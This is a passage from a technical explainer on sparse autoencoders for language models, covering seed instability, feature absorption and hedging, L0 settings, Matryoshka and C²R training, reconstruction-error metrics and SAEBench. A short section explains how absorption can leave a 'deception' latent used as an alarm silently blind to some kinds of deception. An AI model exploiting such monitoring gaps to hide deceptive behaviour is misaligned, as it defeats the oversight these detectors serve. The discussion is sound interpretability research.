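The ReLU latents were the most reproducible but gave the worst reconstruction. More training made TopK latents more stable only up to a point, and about 8% were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. Paulo and Belrose also found that runs agreed more with longer training and less with greater width.

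The unstable latents matter less than their number suggests. Removing them barely affected reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones because the unstable ones fire so rarely. Labels for unstable latents tended to describe spelling, and 39% of them contained the word "substring", compared with 11% of labels for stable latents.

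Individual unstable latents rarely reappeared, but together they covered nearly the same part of the activation space in every run, so they aren't just noise. Similarly, two people could describe positions on the same map using differently rotated axes, with no axes in common.

### When two latents count as the same

All these percentages depend on what counts as a match. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, November 2026) distinguishes three kinds of similarity. Two latents can have similar decoder directions, fire on the same tokens, or have similar effects on the model's output.

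The similarity of two latents' decoder directions doesn't determine how often the latents fire together. If a base64 latent splits into one for letters and one for digits with the same decoder direction, their cosine similarity is 1, but they never fire together. Two latents can also have perpendicular decoder directions and always fire together.

One-to-one matching also handles splits badly. Suppose a latent in one run corresponds to three in another, each with one third of the original's energy (its average squared value). By the measure Suvorikova and colleagues use for firing patterns, the original has a similarity of √(1/3), or about 0.58, with each part. A cut-off of 0.7 would reject all three, although together they do exactly what the original does.

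Their own method allows partial matches. It gives each latent a share of its dictionary's total energy, then distributes the energy of one dictionary over the latents of the other in a way that keeps the total penalty low. The penalty for moving energy is smaller between latents that fire on the same tokens. A third of the split latent's energy goes to each of its three parts.

In TinyStories-1M, a very small model trained on children's stories, two latents from different runs both responded most strongly to "mom", "dad" and "my". The method assigned 99% of the first latent's energy to the second, but that amount made up only 55% of the second latent's energy. A yes-or-no match would hide this difference. The result depends on the texts used for the comparison, and it doesn't establish that the latents have the same meaning or effect.

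Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, directly tested whether matched latents from different runs have similar effects on a model's output, using image models rather than language models. Li removed one latent's contribution, then separately removed its match's contribution, and compared the resulting changes in output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change.

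Between 12% and 70% of matched pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and width. When Li shuffled the matches, none did. Li also found a cheaper check that needs only the activations at the autoencoder's layer:

error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine between the decoder directions, ρ is the cosine between the latents' values across the same tokens, and r is the overall size of the match's values relative to the original's. The error can be 0.25 or less only if c × ρ is at least 0.87. A pair with a decoder cosine of 0.7 therefore fails even if both latents fire on exactly the same tokens, although the studies of language models would count it as a match. On the first test images, this check wrongly predicted the result of the full test for at most 1.3% of pairs.

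### Using a dictionary that isn't unique

A beginner who finds three latents for base64 has learned how one dictionary divides up base64, not how many base64 features the model has. Anyone reporting such a count should also give the autoencoder's width, L0 and type. Beginners can see how the count changes with width by using Google DeepMind's set of Gemma-2-2B autoencoders, which range from about 16,000 to 524,000 latents.

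A beginner can also check whether an interesting latent appears in a second run. On GPT-2 small, this means training another autoencoder with a different seed, finding the latents with the closest decoder directions, and comparing where they fire on the same text. If no single latent matches, several may together cover the same cases. The Gemma Scope autoencoders are less suitable for this check because Google DeepMind's team told Paulo and Belrose that they all started from the same random seed.

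Leask et al. and Paulo and Belrose both conclude that a dictionary can be useful without being unique. A latent that reliably detects French in new text is useful for that purpose even if another run divides French differently. Leask et al. recommend trying several widths for each task. When they used single latents as classifiers on eight datasets, the effect of width varied between datasets.

This reply works when a researcher can test the latent directly. It doesn't help someone who wants a complete list of a model's features, for example to show that none of them concerns deception. A latent missing from one dictionary may turn up in a wider one or in the next run, so its absence is poor evidence that the model lacks the feature.

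## Feature absorption

In one of the Gemma Scope autoencoders for layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, latent 6510 fires on most words that begin with S, but not on "short". Anyone browsing its examples would still label it "starts with S". For "short", another latent, 1085, contributes the information that the word begins with S. This latent fires on "short", "SHORT" and similar variants.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found this case in *A is for Absorption* and used the term feature absorption for the fault, in which a general latent fails to fire on some inputs it should cover because a more specific latent fires instead. Latent 1085's decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it adds about as much of that direction to the reconstruction as latent 6510 would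 have.

Ordinary feature splitting does less harm than absorption. In a layer 0 autoencoder from the same collection, the letter L has one latent for capitals and one for lower case, and a person can easily find and describe both. After absorption, a latent's rule becomes "starts with S, except for 'short'", and a person would be unlikely to guess the exception from the examples.

### Why training favours absorption

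Let p be the direction for "starts with S" and c the direction for everything else the model represents about the word "short". Suppose p and c are perpendicular and each has length 1. Suppose also that c (the child) is present only when p (the parent) is present. The activation on "short" is then p + c.

If each direction has its own latent, both latents fire with a value of 1, so the L1 norm is 2 and the L0 is 2. A single latent with the merged direction (p + c)/√2 reconstructs the activation just as well with a value of √2, so the L1 norm is 1.41 and the L0 is 1.

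The arithmetic is the same as for the blue square, but absorption doesn't need a wider dictionary. The child never appears without the parent, so the merged latent can replace the child's, and two latents are enough either way.

The parent's latent also has to turn off on "short". It can do this with the encoder row p − c, which gives 1 on p and 0 on p + c. The latent's decoder direction is still p, so the logit lens would show nothing wrong.

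Training can reach this solution gradually. When the child's latent has absorbed half of the parent's direction, the parent's latent has a value of 0.5 on "short" and the child's has 1.12, for an L1 norm of 1.62. The norm then keeps falling to 1.41, and the reconstruction stays exact throughout, so no term in the loss opposes the change. Chanin and colleagues prove a similar result for a case in which the child's decoder direction isn't rescaled to length 1. As that direction changes from c to c + p, the reconstruction stays exact and the L1 norm on "short" falls steadily from 2 to 1. A BatchTopK autoencoder trained on artificial features showed the same pattern, even without an L1 penalty.

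Real features vary in strength, but a merged direction always contains parent and child in the same proportion. In an experiment with four artificial features, the parent's latent compensated by firing weakly. When the child was present, this latent fired at 0.22 if the parent had strength 1, and not at all if the strength fell to 0.75. Chanin and colleagues call this partial absorption. It also appeared when 5% of the child's occurrences came without the parent, so it doesn't require a strict hierarchy.

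### The first-letter experiments

Spelling is a convenient test because the right answer is known for every word. Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B a few examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word, and recorded the activation at that word. They trained linear probes to predict the first letter on 80% of the words and tested them on the rest. Most of the autoencoders came from Gemma Scope and had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents. The team trained others on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B.

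The probe shows which words have a readable first letter, and its weights give the reference direction for that letter. In each autoencoder, one or two latents usually stood out as close to this direction. No autoencoder had latents that classified first letters as well as the probes did. The latents tended to be precise but not sensitive in autoencoders with a low L0, and sensitive but not precise in those with a high L0.

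The absorption rate takes four steps to calculate:

1. Find the main latents for a letter by adding latents to a sparse probe for as long as each one clearly improves it. This prevents an ordinary split, like the one for L, from counting as absorption.
2. Collect the words that the linear probe classifies correctly but on which all the main latents are silent.
3. For each of these words, estimate how much ablating each latent lowers the score of the correct letter relative to the average of the other 25.
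4. Count the word as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect leads the next one by at least 1.0 and has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe's direction.

The rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number the probe classifies correctly.

On "short", ablating latent 1085 had an effect of more than 6, while no other latent's effect reached 0.5. When Chanin and colleagues removed the probe's direction from latent 1085 and repeated the ablation, the effect disappeared, so the model does use that small component to name the letter.

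Absorption occurred in every autoencoder they tested. The rate increased with width and with sparsity but showed no clear pattern across layers. Later papers measured it in BatchTopK autoencoders with 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) reports a rate of 49% at an L0 of 40, and *C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 19% at an L0 of 100. The rate also varied between language models. At an L0 of 100, it was 15% in layer 20 of Llama-3-8B but below 1% in the same layer of Qwen3-8B.

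### What a probe can't settle

These rates are for first letters, which are unusually clear-cut. The method needs a property that someone has already named and labelled, so it can't measure absorption in the latents people most want to discover. The calculation also excludes words that the probe gets wrong, even if the model represents their first letter in some other way.

The cosine threshold is weak evidence by itself. In Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 0.021, so roughly one random direction in nine would exceed the threshold of 0.025. Chanin and colleagues use the threshold mainly to avoid unnecessary ablations, and the ablations make the rate credible. Removing the probe's direction is a stronger test, but it isn't used to calculate the rate.

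The rate probably underestimates absorption in the autoencoders it covers. It leaves out words on which several latents share the absorbed direction, and words on which the main latent still fires weakly. The measurement also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then attention has copied the letter to the end of the prompt, so ablating a latent at the word changes little.

### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

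Absorption gets worse as the dictionary gets wider, but narrow dictionaries have a different fault, which *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) calls hedging. When there are too few latents to give two correlated features one each, a single latent learns a mixture of them.

Suppose the parent appears alone on 30% of tokens and with the child on another 10%, and the autoencoder has only one latent, which reads and writes the same direction. If that direction is the parent's, p, the squared error is 1 on tokens with the child and 0 elsewhere, for an average of 0.10. Tilting the direction to 0.96p + 0.29c adds a small error on tokens where the parent appears alone but lowers the average to 0.07. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't help, because adding some of c doesn't make the latent fire on more tokens.

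| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Latents available | One for each feature | One for two features |
| Cause | Pressure for sparsity | Pressure for low reconstruction error |
| Worse in | Wide dictionaries | Narrow dictionaries |
| Features affected | Those where one implies the other | Any that are correlated |
| Effect on the general latent | Exceptions in the encoder, clean decoder direction | The other feature mixed into both |

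Features that rarely occur together also cause hedging, but with the opposite sign, so a latent may include a negative component of a feature unrelated to its label.

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso looked for hedging in real autoencoders by adding 64 latents to a trained one and continuing to train it. An old latent that had contained part of a feature should lose that part once the feature has its own latent. On Gemma-2-2B, they found far more hedging in autoencoders with 4,096 latents or fewer, but some remained even at 65,536. In one test, a single added latent learned to detect links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that changed most was one for "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly in such links.

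### Setting the L0 wrongly

Even a wide enough dictionary mixes features if its L0 is too low. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained autoencoders on 50 artificial features, of which 11 were present on average. The autoencoder with an L0 of 11 learned every feature correctly. With an L0 of 18, it learned many correctly and mixed others, and with an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture.

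At an L0 of 5, the wrong dictionary had a squared error of 2.73, lower than the 4.88 of the correct dictionary restricted to the same L0. When too few latents are allowed to fire, each one reduces the error more if it also includes some of the features that usually occur with its own. Researchers usually compare activation rules by their autoencoders' reconstruction error at the same L0, and this can rank a wrong dictionary above the correct one.

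Nobody knows the right L0 for a language model, but mixing can be detected in the decoder directions. Latents that contain pieces of the same features have more similar directions, which raises the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of latents. For autoencoders with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, this average rose sharply when the L0 fell below about 200. Sparse probes on the latents also worked best at an L0 of around 200. Many of the autoencoders on Neuronpedia have an L0 below 100.

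An L0 of 200 isn't a general rule. The cosine measure is better at ruling out bad L0 values than at choosing a good one, and in one Gemma layer it was nearly flat over a wide range. The Gemma Scope latents for first letters worked best at an L0 between 25 and 100. The usual 32 to 64 on GPT-2 small may be too low, but the experiments didn't include that model. Reading 200 latents per token is also much more work than reading 40.

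Someone unsure of the right L0 should start high. In the experiment with 50 features, autoencoders that started at an L0 of 20 and came down to 11 learned the correct features. Those that started at 2 and went up to 11 still had many wrong features.

### Matryoshka autoencoders

The best-tested remedy for absorption is the Matryoshka autoencoder, named after the Russian nesting dolls. Bussmann and colleagues trained one with 65,536 latents, divided into nested dictionaries made up of the first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents. Each training step works as follows:

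1. Encode the activation once and apply BatchTopK to all 65,536 latents, as usual.
2. Reconstruct the activation from the first 2,048 latents alone and record the squared error.
3. Add the contributions of the next 4,096 latents, record the error again, and continue until all the latents are included.
4. Add up the five errors and use the total as the loss.

The first 2,048 latents contribute to all five reconstructions, while the last group contributes only to the fifth. Common, general features reduce the error on many tokens, so they tend to end up in the early groups, with rarer ones in the later groups.

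Suppose the latent for "starts with S" is in the first group and the latent for "short" is in a later one. Without absorption, the first group reconstructs p + c as p, with a squared error of 1. If the "short" latent has absorbed the parent's direction, the first group contributes nothing on "short", and the error is 2. Absorption still means one fewer active latent on "short", but it now increases the error of every reconstruction that leaves out the "short" latent.

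Matryoshka autoencoders reduced the absorption rate from 49% to 5% at an L0 of 40. They also held the information about each first letter in one latent on average, rather than three. In a small model trained on children's stories, an ordinary autoencoder with 1,000 latents had a latent for female words that did not activate on the name "Lily". A Matryoshka autoencoder with 25,000 latents had a separate latent for "Lily", and its general latent for female words still activated on the name.

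However, the Matryoshka autoencoder explained 70% of the variance instead of 72%, and training took about 50% longer. Its inner dictionaries are also narrow, which brings back hedging. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso reduced the hedging by giving the inner dictionaries less weight in the loss. Absorption subtracts some of the child from the parent's encoder row and hedging adds some, so at the right weight the two roughly cancel out, though no single weight removes both faults for every feature. On Gemma-2-2B, multiplying the weight by about 0.75 with each step inwards gave better results than an ordinary or a standard Matryoshka autoencoder on several tests, though not all.

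Nesting doesn't make dictionaries reproducible either. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that nothing guarantees the same useful features will reappear in another run or at a different sparsity level (L0).

### Penalising absorption across a batch

C²R, short for cross-sample consistency regularization, leaves the dictionary in one piece and adds a penalty to the loss. For each latent, it finds the latent with the most similar decoder direction. The penalty for the pair is

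ρ²(‖z₁‖ + ‖z₂‖)

where ρ is the cosine between the two directions, or zero if they point away from each other. ‖z₁‖ and ‖z₂‖ are the square roots of the sums of the latents' squared values over the whole batch.

Suppose a batch contains 25 tokens with the parent, five of which also have the child. Over the batch, the L1 norms add up to 30 with separate latents and 27.1 with absorption, so an L1 penalty favours absorption. The sum of the batch norms is lower with separate latents, at √25 + √5 = 7.24, than with absorption, at √20 + √10 = 7.63. The full penalty multiplies this sum by ρ², which is 0 for perpendicular directions and 0.5 for p and the merged direction, so the penalty is 0 for separate latents and 3.8 for absorption.

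The batch norms don't always favour separation, for example when the child is present almost every time the parent is. Jin and colleagues derived a condition under which the norms do favour separation and found that it held for 88% of the absorbed pairs they checked in trained autoencoders.

The experiment compared four types of autoencoder on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with five runs of each at an L0 of 100. OrtSAE is an earlier design that penalises similar decoder directions regardless of how strongly the latents fire. The prediction score is 1 if replacing the activations with their reconstructions leaves the model's predictions unchanged, and 0 if it does as much damage as setting the activations to zero.

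| Type | Absorption rate | Prediction score |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 19.1% | 0.9621 |
| OrtSAE | 8.2% | 0.9615 |
| BatchTopK with C²R | 6.6% | 0.9628 |
| Matryoshka | 3.6% | 0.9597 |

C²R removes about two thirds of the absorption without measurably worsening the model's predictions. Its lead over OrtSAE is within the variation between runs. Matryoshka has the lowest absorption rate in the paper's figures, although the text describes C²R as the best of the four. Matryoshka's loss in prediction score is also small, so it looks like the better choice for anyone who mainly wants general latents without gaps.

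### Latents as detectors

Absorption matters for safety because people may use a latent as an alarm. Suppose a latent labelled "deception" fires on a wide range of lies, but the dictionary also has a latent for insurance fraud that has absorbed the deception direction. The "deception" latent then doesn't fire on insurance fraud. These misses are systematic, so checking more text of the same kind won't make up for them.

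The usual checks don't reveal the gap. Every example on the latent's page can be a real case of deception, because absorption lowers the latent's sensitivity but not its precision. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (Gupte, Zhang and Khalili, 2026) points out that a reconstruction score of 0.99 is compatible with 5% of latents behaving wrongly if the others compensate. With absorption, even a perfect score wouldn't rule out the problem, because the merged latent reconstructs the activation exactly.

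Interventions can fail in the same uneven way. Chanin and colleagues tried to change the letter Gemma-2-2B names by setting the latent for the true letter to zero and increasing the latent for another letter. This worked completely on some words and had no effect on others, as one would expect if other latents sometimes encode the letter.

To look for gaps, a researcher can collect as many kinds of labelled cases as possible and check which other latents fire where this one doesn't. If ablating one of them removes the property from the model's output, it has probably absorbed the general direction, and the researcher can add it to the detector. This only finds gaps in the kinds of cases the researcher collected. A "deception" latent that fires on false statements and broken promises could still miss a kind of deception that nobody included.

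## Reconstruction error

Absorption can occur even when a reconstruction is exact, but on real activations every reconstruction leaves something out. Anyone who works only with the latents, such as by training a probe on reconstructions, misses this remainder, x − x̂. Researchers measure its size by comparing the activation x with its reconstruction x̂, or by checking how much worse the language model's predictions become when x̂ replaces x.

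### Explained variance and loss recovered

The comparison of vectors gives the explained variance, the figure to watch during training. As a formula, it is

explained variance = 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − E[x]‖²

Here E is the average over tokens. Many papers instead report the ratio on the right, which they call the normalised squared error or the fraction of variance unexplained.

Explained variance counts every direction equally, whether or not the model uses it. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers isolated a component with only 6% to 7% of the variance of a model's concept vectors. When they replaced this component with another concept's, the second concept appeared among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials. Replacing the remainder, with over 90% of the variance, had this effect in only 5%. Korznikov and colleagues found on artificial data that high explained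 variance also doesn't guarantee that the latents match the true features.

Loss recovered measures the effect on predictions. The researcher runs the language model with reconstructions in place of the activations and records its prediction loss. This is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The score compares this spliced loss with the original loss and with the loss when the activations are removed, usually by setting them to zero:

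loss recovered = (removed − spliced) / (removed − original)

Suppose the original loss is 3.3, the spliced loss is 3.5 and the removed loss is 13.3. Loss recovered is then 9.8/10, or 98%, mainly because the removed loss is so high. A model that gave each of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens the same probability would have a loss of only 10.8, so almost any reconstruction looks good compared with 13.3.

A rise of 0.2 in loss is large for a language model. It multiplies the typical probability of the right token by e^(−0.2), or 0.82. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues report Gemma-7B's loss with parts of layer 20 set to zero. Removing the whole output of the MLP layer raises the loss by only 0.15 from its normal 2.54, while removing the residual stream raises it to 19.59.

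The same score can therefore correspond to very different increases in loss. At that layer, 98% loss recovered means that the loss rises by 0.34 for a residual-stream autoencoder but by only 0.003 for one on the MLP output. Rajamanoharan and colleagues suggest reporting the raw rise in loss, or replacing the activations with their mean instead of zero. Neither alternative changes the ranking of autoencoders at the same place in the same model, because the measures differ only by a constant shift and scale.

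Gao and colleagues express the damage as lost training compute, by estimating how much compute it would take to train a language model with the same loss as the spliced one. Their autoencoder with 16 million latents had a loss recovered of 98.2% on GPT-4, but the spliced model only matched the loss of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. A language model's loss falls slowly as training compute grows, so a small rise in loss corresponds to a large cut in compute.

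### Reading a sparsity-fidelity curve

An autoencoder that uses more latents per token can reconstruct its input more accurately, so neither measure means much without the L0. To compare two designs, researchers train several autoencoders of each with different values of λ or k, then plot each one's fidelity against its L0. The points for each design form a curve.

The vertical gap between two curves is the difference in fidelity at the same L0, and the horizontal gap is the number of extra latents per token one design needs for the same fidelity. If one curve is higher everywhere, that design reconstructs better at any sparsity, but if the curves cross, the better choice depends on the L0. The dictionaries being compared should also have the same width, because a wider dictionary usually has a lower error. The far right of the plot is uninformative because reconstruction becomes trivial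 as L0 approaches the activation's dimension.

Some of the error at a low L0 comes from training at that L0. Rajamanoharan and colleagues replaced the encoders of trained autoencoders with a slower search, which let them use the same dictionary at any L0. For ReLU autoencoders, dictionaries trained at an L0 of about 100 gave better reconstructions than those trained at about 10, even when the search could use only 10 latents.

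### What the latents miss

Gao and colleagues found that a power law in dictionary width fits the error better with an added constant, which suggests that some error would remain at any width. A wide enough dictionary would remove any error due to missing features, but they suspect that activations also contain something like unstructured noise. Shi and colleagues note that the error on purely random data scaled as width to the power −0.04, compared with −0.26 on GPT-2 small. Doubling the width would therefore remove about 3% of the error on random data and 16% on GPT-2 small's activations.

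Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied reconstruction error. They took published autoencoders for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B and fitted a linear formula that predicts the error vector from the activation. They fitted it on 150,000 activations and tested it on another 97,000.

A linear formula can predict the error left by a missing feature. If no latent covers direction u, and all the decoder directions are perpendicular to it, the error along u is (u·x)u, which is linear in x. When a latent fires but shouldn't, the resulting error depends on a threshold, so a linear formula can't fully reproduce it.

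The formula predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vector, depending on the autoencoder. A separate formula predicted 70% to 95% of the variance in the error's squared length. Reconstructions were about 10% too short, and this shrinkage would also produce a predictable error, but that error would point in the same direction as the activation. The predicted error had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with the activation, so shrinkage doesn't explain most of it.

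Engels and colleagues summarise the result for the error vector as "about half". This figure is rough because, as Shi and colleagues point out, it averages the scores of the activation's coordinates without weighting them by variance.

Growing the dictionary mostly reduced the predictable part. In the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, the rest stayed roughly constant at a fixed L0, though it seemed to fall somewhat in other layers. For layer 20 of the 9B model, at an L0 of about 60, the total fraction of variance unexplained followed

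0.186 + 2.708 × width^(−0.317)

This gives an unexplained share of about 31% for 16,384 latents and 22% for a million. Even an infinitely wide dictionary would leave 18.6%, although that limit extrapolates far beyond the widths tested. Large autoencoders also tended to fail on the same tokens as small ones.

Engels and colleagues trained a new autoencoder on each part to see whether the unpredictable part contains features that a dictionary could still learn. The autoencoder for the unpredictable part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the predictable part, and its latents were about five percentage points less interpretable. These small gaps are weak evidence that the two parts differ in kind. Both parts raised the model's loss roughly in proportion to their size, so the unpredictable part isn't harmless noise.

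A stronger encoder didn't help much. Gradient pursuit, which searches for a good set of latents step by step, lowered the total error by 3% to 5% but left the unpredictable part almost unchanged. Autoencoders for the components just before layer 20 could predict up to about 10% of the total error. Some of what an autoencoder misses at one layer may therefore be detectable in the earlier components that produced it.

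### Features that are not single directions

Features that take up several dimensions may also cause reconstruction error. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in a circle, in calendar order, and the months in another. The researchers found the circles using sparse autoencoders. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B also use such circles for sums like "two days after Monday".

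No single latent can represent a circle, but in the example from Michaud and colleagues, two neighbouring latents could together reconstruct any point on it exactly. If only one latent could fire at a time, the average squared error on a circle of radius 1 would be 0.18 with four evenly spaced latents, 0.05 with eight and 0.006 with 24. Adding more latents would keep reducing the error but never bring it to zero.

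The days of the week may not need this treatment, because Llama-3.1-8B seems to use only seven points on the circle, and seven latents, one per day, could reconstruct those exactly. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, moved the model's activations around the circle in equal steps at an early layer. Predictions changed little near each day and quickly between days. Mentioning a time of day shifted the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Moving the activation along the circle also had almost no effect on which hour the model predicted.

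This finding covers only the days of the week. Other features may really be continuous. Shi and colleagues describe tests on Llama-3.1-8B in which five types of autoencoder spread curved features over far more latents than the features have dimensions. But nobody has shown how much of the remaining error comes from curved features.

### SAEBench

Most new autoencoder designs have aimed for a better sparsity-fidelity curve. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues tested whether a better curve makes autoencoders better at anything else in *SAEBench* (2025). They trained over 200 autoencoders on the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents and L0 values from 20 to 1,000. The seven types were ReLU, gated, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka and p-annealing, which changes the form of the sparsity penalty during training. They scored each autoencoder on eight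 measures.

| Measure | What a good autoencoder does |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Preserves the language model's predictions |
| Automated interpretability | Has latents whose labels predict when they fire |
| Sparse probing | Captures a known property, such as sentiment, in one latent or a few |
| Absorption | Has first-letter latents without gaps |
| RAVEL | Lets a researcher move Paris to Japan in the model while its people still speak French |
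| Unlearning | Lets a researcher suppress biology knowledge and keep other knowledge |
| Spurious correlation removal | Lets a researcher stop a classifier for professions from relying on gender by zeroing a few latents |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Keeps classes apart, so that zeroing one class's latents damages only that class's probe |

Better reconstruction did not reliably bring better results on the other measures. Among the widest autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK had the best reconstruction curve at L0 values below 100, and Matryoshka came fifth of the seven types. But Matryoshka scored best on five of the eight measures in the usual L0 range: absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation. Gated autoencoders recovered more of the loss than p-annealing ones but showed more absorption. ReLU autoencoders had the worst reconstruction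 curve, yet with an L0 above 200 they were the best at sparse probing with a single latent.

Widening the autoencoders from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents improved loss recovered and automated interpretability for every type. But it worsened absorption for every type, though only slightly for Matryoshka, and made most types worse at removing spurious correlations. Karvonen and colleagues suggest an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise between the measures.

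These rankings may not hold for a smaller model. Matryoshka's advantage in removing spurious correlations didn't appear on Pythia-160M, perhaps because the model represents professions and demographic groups only weakly.

Some of the measures also turned out to be poor. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tested six of them and recommends dropping two, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation. When the tests zeroed 500 latents, both scores fell as training went on, as if an untrained autoencoder were better. On artificial data, an autoencoder with 4,096 true directions and exact values scored lower on spurious correlation removal than 11 of 35 trained ones.

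Two of Matryoshka's five wins depend on these measures. A third, on sparse probing, is also uncertain. Chanin reran the single-latent version on one unchanged autoencoder and concluded that a difference between two single runs is meaningful only if it is at least about 0.035 in accuracy. In the original comparison, the scores for different designs fell within a narrow range. The evidence from absorption and RAVEL is stronger, since other work has confirmed the drop in absorption and the audit found RAVEL's overall score precise.

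Noise may also explain part of the disagreement between the measures. When Chanin compared very different autoencoders, their rankings on the different measures agreed moderately (average correlation 0.44), but the rankings of similar autoencoders hardly agreed at all (0.08). No other measure distinguished autoencoders as clearly as squared error. Researchers can therefore easily show that a new design reconstructs slightly better, but they have difficulty showing that its latents are more useful.

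### Training against the model's outputs

If squared error rewards the wrong things, one alternative is to train the autoencoder to preserve the language model's predictions. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) did this with GPT-2 small in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*. At each training step, they ran the model once normally and once with the autoencoder's reconstruction in place of the original activations. They updated only the autoencoder's weights, using a loss that added the usual L1 penalty to the KL divergence between the two runs' next-token probabilities, which is zero when the probabilities are identical.

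At the same L0, the end-to-end autoencoders raised the language model's loss by less than 45% as much as ordinary ones. Three of them, each starting with 46,080 latents, did similar damage to its predictions but needed very different numbers of latents:

| Trained to match | L0 | Live latents | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The activation | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| The output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
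| The output and the activations at later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

An autoencoder trained to preserve predictions will do well on a measure of predictions, so this result doesn't show that its latents are better in other ways. But it does show that ordinary training uses latents for things that hardly affect the output. At one point in the model, the direction with the most variance had no noticeable effect after the first token. Shi and colleagues report that the ordinary autoencoder used 593 latents for this direction, while an end-to-end one used two.

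The model may also reach the right prediction from the reconstruction through different computations. When the autoencoder was trained only to match the model's outputs, activations at later layers were much further from their normal values. Its latents also changed from one random seed to another. Adding the squared error at later layers to the loss largely fixed both problems, and the resulting latents scored at least as well as ordinary ones on automated interpretability. End-to-end training still took 2 to 3.5 times as long as ordinary training.

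Adding the KL divergence only in a short final stage of training gives most of the benefit with less compute. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, trained autoencoders on squared error as usual and added the KL term only for the last 25 million tokens. Rescaling the KL term in every batch to equal the squared error preserved the relative strength of the sparsity penalty. This method cut the rise in loss by 20% to 50%. On Gemma-2-2B it matched or beat full end-to-end training at k values of 40, 80 and 160, but not at 20.

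The effect on other measures was mixed. ReLU autoencoders improved on sparse probing and RAVEL but got worse at removing spurious correlations. The decline matters little because that measure has problems. Karvonen expects the extra stage to help most in circuit analysis, where researchers trace how latents affect one another and have to include the reconstruction error as an unexplained part. This error can be important. Shi and colleagues cite a study in which removing the residual-stream errors severely disrupted the circuits.

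## Comparisons with neurons, random directions and untrained models

An average interpretability score of 0.90 means little without a baseline. If random directions score 0.50 on the same test, training the autoencoder has helped, but if they score 0.88, the high score is mostly due to the test or the text. A readable latent is therefore weak evidence until a simpler baseline has failed to produce one. That baseline can be an autoencoder with random parts, a language model with random weights, or the model's own neurons.

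### Recovering known features

Researchers can compare latents directly with the true features when they use artificial data. Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and built each activation by adding about 20 of them at varying strengths. They then trained autoencoders with 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, so both settings matched the data. They counted a feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with some decoder direction was above 0.8.

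When all the features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the 3,200 features. BatchTopK found 3. TopK found 99.9%, which the researchers attribute to its stricter rule leaving less room for other solutions. TopK's success is surprising because the number of features present varied between activations, mostly from 11 to 29, and TopK can't adjust to that variation as BatchTopK can.

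In a second, more realistic dataset, the most common feature appeared in about 1 activation in 16 and the rarest in about 1 in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

These low percentages matter less for some purposes, because common features make up much of the data. An autoencoder that recovers exactly the most common 8% of features covers about 55% of all feature occurrences in this dataset. That might be enough to describe typical activations, but it is of little help to someone looking for a rare feature, and the explained variance doesn't show that rare features are missing.

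Korznikov and colleagues argue that real activations, where features are correlated, would only be harder. But they should be easier in one respect, because false readings for absent features shrink as the number of dimensions grows. With 20 random directions present in 100 dimensions, the false reading is typically √(20/100), or about 0.45. In Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, even 160 features at once would give only about 0.26.

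The L0 also matters. Korznikov and colleagues repeated the test on SynthSAEBench, the artificial dataset with 16,384 features, and measured the average cosine between each feature and its closest latent. Raising k from 20 to 100 raised this average from 0.64 to 0.83 for TopK and from 0.32 to 0.49 for BatchTopK. That fits the earlier finding that latents mix features when the L0 is too low. A low L0 can't explain the failures in the 100-dimensional test, where the L0 was right.

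### Autoencoders with random parts

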